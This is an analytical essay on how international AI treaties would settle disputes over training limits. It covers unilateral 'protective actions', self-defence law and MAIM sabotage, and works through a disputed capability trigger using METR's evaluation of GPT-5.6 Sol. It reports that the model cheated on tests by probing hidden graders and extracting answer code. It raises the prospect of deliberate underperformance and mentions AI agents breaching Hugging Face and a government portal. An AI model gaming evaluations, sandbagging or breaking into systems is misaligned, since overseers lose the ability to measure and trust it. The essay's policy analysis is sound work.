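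MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a different council. Five of its fifteen members are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, the other ten are elected by region, and it decides most questions by majority. With all fifteen voting, eight could find that the United States or China had violated the treaty, and neither could veto the finding. *A Tentative Draft* describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law", but its council would be a much better answer to the problem of states judging their own cases.

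Scher and colleagues justify the two-member council on the grounds that power over the agreement should reflect geopolitical realities and that a small council can change the rules quickly. The United States and China would also find it easier to join an organisation that could not condemn them. They might refuse to join the larger one, and if either stayed out, the agreement could not halt the most advanced training. But the two-member council would be unable to act when one of its members cheats.

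### Protective actions by a single party

Under Article XII, any party may take protective actions without relying on the Council if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. The target can be a party, a state outside the agreement or a private group.

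Under the article, the action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations, milder steps should come first, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting party may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. As soon as security permits, it must publish a statement identifying its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

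The list of milder steps is not exhaustive, but it omits the dispute procedure in Article XI. Under Article I, parties commit to that procedure to minimise unnecessary protective actions, so a lawyer could argue that a party must try it first. But Article XII does not require a Council finding before a party acts, so a party could send its question, receive an unconvincing answer on the fifth day and attack on the sixth.

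A reviewing body could assess whether the evidence was credible without deferring to the government that relied on it, because "credible evidence" is not self-judging wording like "which it considers necessary" in the GATT. Under Article XII the reviewing body is the Executive Council, which could order remedies if it found an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. If the United States had attacked a Chinese data centre, the United States could block that finding too. In the book-site version, the larger council at least reports each review to a conference of all the parties.

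The parties also promise not to answer "measured" protective actions with reprisals or sanctions. This promise would probably fail in the first serious dispute, because it covers only actions that satisfy the article. A government whose data centre has been attacked will say that the evidence was false and the attack excessive, and that it is therefore free to respond. The Council will be unable to rule against either side.

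Article XII gives a state more power to act on its own judgment than the Air Services award or Resolution 2231 did, since neither let a state use force merely because it believed another had broken an agreement.

### The hope that parties will wait

Scher and colleagues, wary of hasty action, chose short deadlines in the hope that parties would "wait for rulings" before taking protective actions. But they concede that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions that they deem necessary" for their own security.

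This is true as a statement about power. A treaty cannot physically stop a missile, and a voting rule will not deter a government that expects a rival's AI to kill its population. But a treaty can determine whether that government acts lawfully. The draft could have prohibited protective actions until the Council had ruled, or allowed them without a ruling only in defined emergencies. A desperate government might break that rule, but other states would know it had, and less desperate governments would have a reason to wait.

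The drafters consider deterrence the core of the agreement, and they think that openly stating the consequences of cheating will make it less likely. Similar agreements often leave the threat of force unspoken. The drafters also described protective actions in detail in the hope of restraining them. This is reasonable, because other governments can hold a state to its promise to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping. But the argument is strongest when violations are obvious. When two governments disagree about the facts, explicit permission to attack makes an attack based on a mistaken accusation more likely.

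The draft therefore replaces auto-interpretation in some areas and restores it in others. States give up their own judgment about whether they may start a monitored training run, and most also accept the United States' and China's findings of breach. When those two accuse each other, the Council can only discuss the evidence, and each returns to its own reading. Article XII lets either use force based on that reading.

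### The claim of self-defence

The draft bases protective actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence, and argues that the scale and speed of the threat from superintelligence may require a state to act first. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the agreement as acknowledging "the right of states" to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. This wording implies that the right already exists, whereas Article XII of the draft "authorizes" the actions.

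But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI system is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

Some governments and lawyers believe that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent. Article XII goes further because it applies when the prohibited AI activity is under way or imminent, even though an attack by the resulting system might be years away or never come. Scher and colleagues set the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP below the level at which they expected systems built with current algorithms to be dangerous. Yet under the agreement's definition, a party that exceeded the limit without authorisation would be trying to build superintelligence. The requirement of necessity should rule out bombing a data centre over a training run slightly above the limit, but the government planning the attack would be the first to judge whether it was necessary.

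A defender of the draft could answer that the Charter's drafters were thinking of armies, and that a state that waits for a superintelligence to attack will have no chance to defend itself. If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, this is a strong moral argument, and a government might well act on it, but it is weaker as law. The International Court of Justice did not extend self-defence to stopping the mere development of a dangerous technology, even in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons.

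The parties might instead rely on consent, since a state can allow foreign forces to operate on its territory. A state that joined the agreement would arguably have accepted protective actions in advance. It is doubtful that this general consent would still be valid if the state objected to a particular attack, and Article 103 of the Charter gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in other treaties. Consent also could not justify an attack on a state that had never joined.

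The precedents in the draft do not fill this gap. They include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that governments use force to stop weapons programmes, but not that doing so was lawful. Scher and colleagues offer precedents mainly as evidence of what is feasible.

Abecassis, one of the four authors, has presented the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals facing a common threat. This description fits action against a third state that both great powers consider dangerous better than it fits an attack by one of them on the other. The two powers could also ask the Security Council to authorise action against a third state, which would remove the conflict with the Charter, though France, Russia or the United Kingdom could veto it.

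### Relaxing the limits and leaving the agreement

The parties would also have to decide when advanced training had become safe enough to resume. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, including an established consensus on methods for controlling superintelligence, but leave the details open. Their agreement has no end date, and raising the limits permanently would require the Council's consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the limits in place by refusing to agree.

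Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, but the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Finke does not want the organisation to decide alone because its conditions might be too strict or too lax for some parties. He also suggests the agreement of a chosen group of parties could be enough.

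A single holdout could keep the limits in force indefinitely under the MIRI draft, but under Finke's proposal it could apparently let them expire by refusing both the conditions and an extension. A government that expected to win an AI race would prefer Finke's version, since it would only need to refuse for five years.

Both proposals let a party withdraw because of extraordinary events, and the party itself would be the main judge of those events. The MIRI draft uses the familiar arms-control wording, "if it decides", and requires twelve months' notice. Finke recommends four months. He imagines a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre that he found took about four months, so a longer notice period might let the outsider catch up. He would leave out the withdrawal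 clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

Other parties may still dispute a withdrawal. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many of the remaining parties do not recognise its departure. Finke mentions this case but does not propose a way to resolve such disputes. He also suggests that an outsider's progress might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention. This is doubtful, because the Convention requires a change that the parties did not foresee, and drafters who provide for states outside the agreement have foreseen such progress.

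Under the MIRI draft, a government could judge for itself whether it had good reason to withdraw, but withdrawing would gain it little if it wanted to resume training. During the twelve months of notice, the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. After it has left, any remaining party with credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence may still take protective action against it.

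## A disputed AI capability trigger under three sets of rules

The MIRI draft mainly limits computation, whereas this example uses a capability trigger. Suppose that training must halt once a model's 50% time horizon exceeds 48 hours. State A says that a model being trained by a laboratory in State B has passed this limit, and State B denies it. Both states are imaginary, but the test results in their dispute come from a real model.

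### Three scores for one model

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need for the task. It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its draft submissions to find out about the secret tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

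METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave about 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

| Treatment of cheating | Best estimate (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) | Best estimate above 48? | Whole interval above 48? |
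|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | No | No |
| Discarded | About 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Yes | No |
| Counts as success | Over 270 | None published | Yes | Unknown |

Suppose B's model gets the same results. B can argue that the limit uses METR's measure and should follow METR's usual method. A model that steals the answer has not completed the task in any ordinary sense. B can add that METR, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly beyond the state of the art.

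A can reply that the limit is meant to stop dangerous models, and that the ability to break into a test's hidden files is worrying. A run that ends in cheating also doesn't show that the model would have failed without cheating. B's method gives a lower score to a laboratory whose model cheats more often, which is an odd way to measure danger. A can make a more modest case by discarding the spoiled runs, as researchers often do with bad data, and relying on the estimate of 71 hours.

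B has the better argument on these figures, because A's only moderate estimate has an interval that starts at 13 hours. But neither government is necessarily lying. The limit is about twice as long as the longest tasks in the test, so any score near 48 hours would be an extrapolation, and careful engineers could disagree about it even if the model never cheated.

### The instruments in place in November 2026

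If A and B have no treaty, and A has only announced the 48-hour limit, their position resembles that of the United States and China. As of late November 2026, no treaty obliged either country to stop training AI at any level of capability. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it regulates AI supplied or used in the Union and doesn't require rival powers to stop training. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no limit on training.

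The United States has relied on a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside evaluator and have a board committee oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore score the same model under different rules without breaking the accord.

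American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, citing the Chinese foreign ministry, that the two governments agreed at a summit in Washington later that month to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

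The incident channel will need its own trigger. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says the governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a website and did no damage would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's. The details were still unsettled on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

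That day Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. States can bind themselves without a formal document, but only if they intend to, and Bessent's summary doesn't establish that intent. Even if the understanding were binding, it concerns the use of AI in war and would not restrict a training run.

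### What A may do without a treaty

B may continue training unless a general rule forbids it. A's best argument is the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, and recent incidents weaken any claim that such harm is unforeseeable. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

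But those incidents mainly support a duty to supervise and contain AI agents. They don't show that a careful state must stop training at a 48-hour time horizon, a figure that A chose itself. A time horizon on coding tasks is also only indirect evidence of danger to other countries. METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would make fully automated AI research possible, whichever way it counted the cheating.

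A can still use retorsion, such as ending research cooperation, refusing visas to B's engineers or stopping the sale of chips that no agreement entitles B to buy. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent. Such restrictions are retorsion if no trade obligation forbids them.

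A cannot take countermeasures without a breach by B. The Lotus judgment also bars A from sending officials into B's data centre to switch off the chips.

### The prediction of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to interfere anyway. They reason that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it controls the system or loses control of it, so the rivals will disable the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

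A rival would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly corrupt the training so that the finished model performs poorly, or openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling and power systems. Missile strikes would come later, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. They doubt that a state could protect its project by burying the data centre, since building underground could take three to five times as long and saboteurs could strike during construction.

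They write that a project can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". This may well be right as a forecast, but as a rule it would give A more power than a self-judging clause does, because B never agreed to let A's belief decide anything.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that rivals cannot observe each other well enough. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing project, mistake its purpose, and sabotage it. It might also miss a new algorithm that matters more than the chips, much as the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with an efficient model in January 2025. He also warns that each side may attack early because it expects the other to do so.

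Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that their proposals would reduce them by having states open their projects to verification and discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage. They are right that A could misread B's work even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But their answer is strongest once the proposed inspections exist. Before then, A would be acting on the poor information that worries Arnold.

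Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it is self-defence rather than aggression, and that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. They expect international norms to become more accepting of sabotage as governments understand the danger. That may happen, but training a model is still not an armed attack, and A cannot rely on a rule that states have not yet accepted.

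Other critics complain that MAIM has no clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, the point at which AI systems autonomously develop the next generation of AI. They also defend some ambiguity, pointing out that the law often uses vague words such as "reasonable". This comparison overlooks the role of courts, which can decide after an accident whether a driver took reasonable care, even if the driver did not know exactly what that required. If A sabotages B's project, there may be no court to decide whether A's alarm was reasonable.

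A model with GPT-5.6 Sol's results would probably not have crossed that red line, given METR's view that it could not fully automate AI research. A government that followed the published version of MAIM would therefore have little reason to sabotage B's project yet, though one that merely feared the 270-hour estimate might do so anyway.

### When a cyber intrusion violates sovereignty

A missile strike on B's data centre would plainly be a use of force. Much of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would happen through computer networks, and states disagree about how international law applies to such operations. In 2018 the British government said that international law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations. In its view, an operation below the level of force is unlawful if it coercively intervenes in matters that another state may decide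 for itself. France took a stricter position in 2019, treating a state's unauthorised penetration of French computer systems as a possible violation of sovereignty in itself. Other governments and many lawyers look at an operation's effects, especially whether it damages equipment or stops it from working.

If A's intelligence service copied B's training records without disturbing the run, Britain would probably see no breach of sovereignty, but France might. If A corrupted the run, the operation could be unlawful even under the British approach, because A would be forcing B to abandon a project it was free to pursue. If A destroyed the cooling system, most governments would see a violation, and some would call it a use of force. The legal doubt is therefore greatest for spying and smallest for the attacks most likely to stop the project.

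The Lotus judgment doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the judges were thinking of officials who enter another country or board its ships. An officer from A who remotely deletes files in B's data centre never leaves A, and governments disagree about whether that matters. B could accuse A of an unlawful intrusion and take countermeasures of its own, while A insisted it had broken no rule.

### A treaty that does not say who decides

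Suppose now that A, B and several other states have joined a treaty containing the 48-hour trigger, but the treaty doesn't specify a test or a body to settle disputes. If B's model has passed the limit, B breaks the treaty by continuing to train it. A may then take countermeasures under the International Law Commission's conditions.

A can take countermeasures only in response to an actual breach, not merely a sincere belief that one occurred. A would normally have to prove the breach, since it is relying on it to excuse its own conduct. On the figures in this dispute, A would probably fail, as Hungary did in the Danube case. If a court later decided that cheating counts as failure, any countermeasure A had taken would have been unlawful from the start.

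A would have less trouble showing that a breach affected it. When a treaty's value depends on every party's restraint, one party's prohibited training can change the position of all the others.

The countermeasure must also aim to make B comply. While the run continues, A can demand that B stop it. If the run has already finished and the treaty prohibits only training, the breach may have ended, leaving A to seek reparation. A could ask B to delete the model or restrict access to it, but the treaty might not specify which. Its drafters would do better to specify what happens to a model trained in breach.

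Before acting, A must call on B to comply, announce its response and offer to negotiate. In an urgent case, A may skip the announcement and the offer, but it must still make the demand. A training run that could finish within weeks could well qualify as urgent. Secret sabotage fits these conditions badly, because B cannot end the damage by complying if it doesn't know that A caused it. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it an advantage that MAIM can deter a rival even when nobody can identify the saboteur, but a state that wants to justify its act as a countermeasure needs the other side to know what it is doing and why.

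The response must be proportionate to the injury, and it may not involve force. A could withhold the reports it owes B, or suspend chip deliveries it promised in a trade treaty. Neither would put B's population at risk, and A could reverse both once B complied. If A and B had accepted a dispute procedure in another treaty, and that procedure covered their disagreement, A would also have to keep following it.

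### Resuming training in reply

A may be more interested in catching up than in withholding reports. If B is training a prohibited model, A's government will face pressure to train one too. The Air Services award seems to offer some support for doing so, since the arbitrators thought a response in kind could restore equality between the parties.

The other parties are the main legal obstacle. A promised State C that it would halt, and C has done nothing wrong. A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the state responsible for the original wrong, so B's conduct cannot excuse A's breach towards C. If A instead stopped trading with B and some of C's companies lost business as a result, that harm would be a side effect, and A would not have broken a promise to C.

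A could instead try to suspend the treaty, which a party to a disarmament treaty may do after a material breach. This would deal with the objection about C, but A would have to prove the breach and, normally, give notice and wait for objections. C could then make the same argument, and the treaty might no longer restrain anyone within months.

Responding in kind is also less attractive here than it was in aviation, because if A trained a model in reply, A and B would be equal again but everyone would be in more danger. It would also be unclear how large A's response was. The arbitrators could compare three weekly flights with six, but A and B would have to measure A's new model with the same disputed test.

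A countermeasure should, as far as possible, allow a state to resume performing its obligation later. This requirement of reversibility can be read in two ways. On a literal reading, A can satisfy it by training for six months and then stopping, because A would then be performing its duty to halt again, much as the United States could have resumed sending its nuclear data to Russia.

A would still have the model, however. It could delete the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, but nobody could be sure that no copy remained. Its engineers would also remember which methods had worked. The other parties therefore could not be returned to the position they were in before A trained the model. The International Court of Justice left reversibility open in the Danube case, so A could defend the literal reading. The stricter reading fits better with the temporary nature of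 countermeasures, and a court that accepted it would count the model's permanence against A.

A less harmful option for A would be to assemble the chips and data for a training run without starting it. Under the reasoning in the Danube case, this would be mere preparation if the treaty prohibited only training. B would have a reason to settle, and A could still dismantle the project. But C and the others would have less warning if A later decided to start the run.

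| A's response | Effect on parties that comply | Can A undo it? | Lawful as a countermeasure if B is in breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold reports owed to B | Small, if A still reports to the others | Mostly, by sending them later | Probably |
| Suspend promised chip deliveries to B | Mainly commercial side effects | Yes, by resuming deliveries | Probably, if proportionate |
| Secretly corrupt B's training run | Possible damage to shared networks or services | Only partly | Doubtful |
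| Resume its own training | Breaks A's promise to them and adds to the danger | No, A keeps what it has learned | No, as regards those parties |

### A treaty with a panel and a fixed test

In the last version of the dispute, the treaty requires A and B to go before an independent panel whose rulings bind them both. It also contains a test protocol that specifies the tasks, the software through which the model acts, the exact prompts, how cheating is treated, and whether the best estimate or the whole interval must exceed 48 hours. METR believes that the prompts, like the wording of the tasks, can influence how often a model cheats.

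If the protocol adopted METR's usual method, the result would be 11.3 hours and B could continue. If it discarded cheating and used the best estimate, the result would be 71 hours and B would have to stop. Either way, A and B could no longer choose the method that suited them after seeing the scores.

A fixed method can, however, be wrong every time. If cheating counts as failure, a dangerous model may score below the limit, and its laboratory has less reason to stop the cheating. If cheating counts as success, a model that merely exploits a badly built test may trigger a halt to a harmless project. Laboratories could also prepare their models for a known set of tasks. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, so a more capable model might perform badly on purpose. The panel would need some tasks that take people much longer than a day. It would also have to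 replace the tasks from time to time, and each replacement could reopen the argument about the limit.

The panel would also need better access than METR had. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Under the treaty, B would have to guarantee the panel access to unfinished versions of the model, because a test at the end of training would come too late to stop the training run.

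### A halt while the panel decides

The treaty could require B to pause the run when A files a complaint with credible technical evidence. The argument for a provisional halt is that B's laboratory can save the unfinished model and continue later if the complaint is wrong, but nobody can reliably undo the result if the complaint is right and B has been allowed to finish.

A pause would also make B's compliance easier to judge. Inspectors might not be able to tell whether the time horizon was 11 hours or 71, but they could check whether the chips were still training the model. If B ignored the order to pause, it would be in breach even if the panel later found that the model had never reached the limit. A could then respond to that breach without proving its interpretation of the test.

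False alarms would be expensive. Suppose B's laboratory uses 100,000 chips, which cost two dollars an hour each and would sit idle during a pause. A 30-day pause would cost $144 million, not counting the advantage to competitors. Four mistaken complaints in a year would stop the laboratory for 120 days. A's own companies might profit from each pause, so A would have a motive to complain on weak evidence.

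The treaty could make A pay if its complaint is rejected, though this might discourage poorer states from reporting a real danger. It could also require A to pause its own comparable training until the ruling. Both sides would then give something up, as in the Air Services case, and a government that complained only to gain time would benefit less. The rule would do little to discourage false alarms from a state with no advanced AI industry, because that state would have nothing comparable to pause.

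As long as the panel was able to protect A, A would also lose most of its right to start countermeasures. If the panel then wrongly cleared B, A would have to accept the ruling or consider leaving the treaty. Governments that trust their own intelligence services more than any panel may find this harder to accept than what they would lose by pausing.

### The deadline and the default

A pause without a deadline could turn an accusation into a permanent ban. Thirty days would be very fast compared with the Danube case, but it might not be enough to build new tasks, repeat the test and hear both sides. A shorter deadline would reduce the burden on B but make a mistaken ruling more likely. Without a pause, even thirty days could be too long. Abecassis has argued that automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range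 from months to years.

The treaty also needs a default rule for when the panel misses its deadline or cannot reach a conclusion. METR's evaluation suggests that this could happen often. An honest panel with the same evidence might report that it had no reliable measurement, and the default rule would then decide the dispute.

If the halt continued by default, A would win whenever the evidence was unclear. This rule, which resembles the Iran snapback, protects against a dangerous model, but any panel member who wanted B to stop would only have to delay the decision. If the halt lapsed by default, B could benefit by withholding records until time ran out.

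A more balanced rule would make the default depend on B's cooperation. If B refused access, the halt would continue. If B cooperated but the first test produced no reliable result, the panel would get one more period to run a better test, after which the halt would lapse. B would lose up to sixty days, and a poor test could still miss a dangerous model. Governments that consider the danger extreme would want the halt to continue, while those that expect many false alarms would not.

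The treaty should also let the panel rule on whether a complaint is valid, a power nobody had over the snapback notices. B could claim, for example, that A's complaint was void because A had itself trained a prohibited model. B should have to keep the run paused while the panel decides.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would accept such restraints, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a halt. They also think that a treaty without verification would be ineffective and that states would break it unless threatened with force. Access for inspectors would help with verification, but it would not address military demand or the need for a threat of force. B might sign while its model was far below the 48-hour limit, then give notice of withdrawal as the model approached it. To prevent that, the treaty would have to preserve the panel's powers, including its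 power to order a halt, throughout the notice period.
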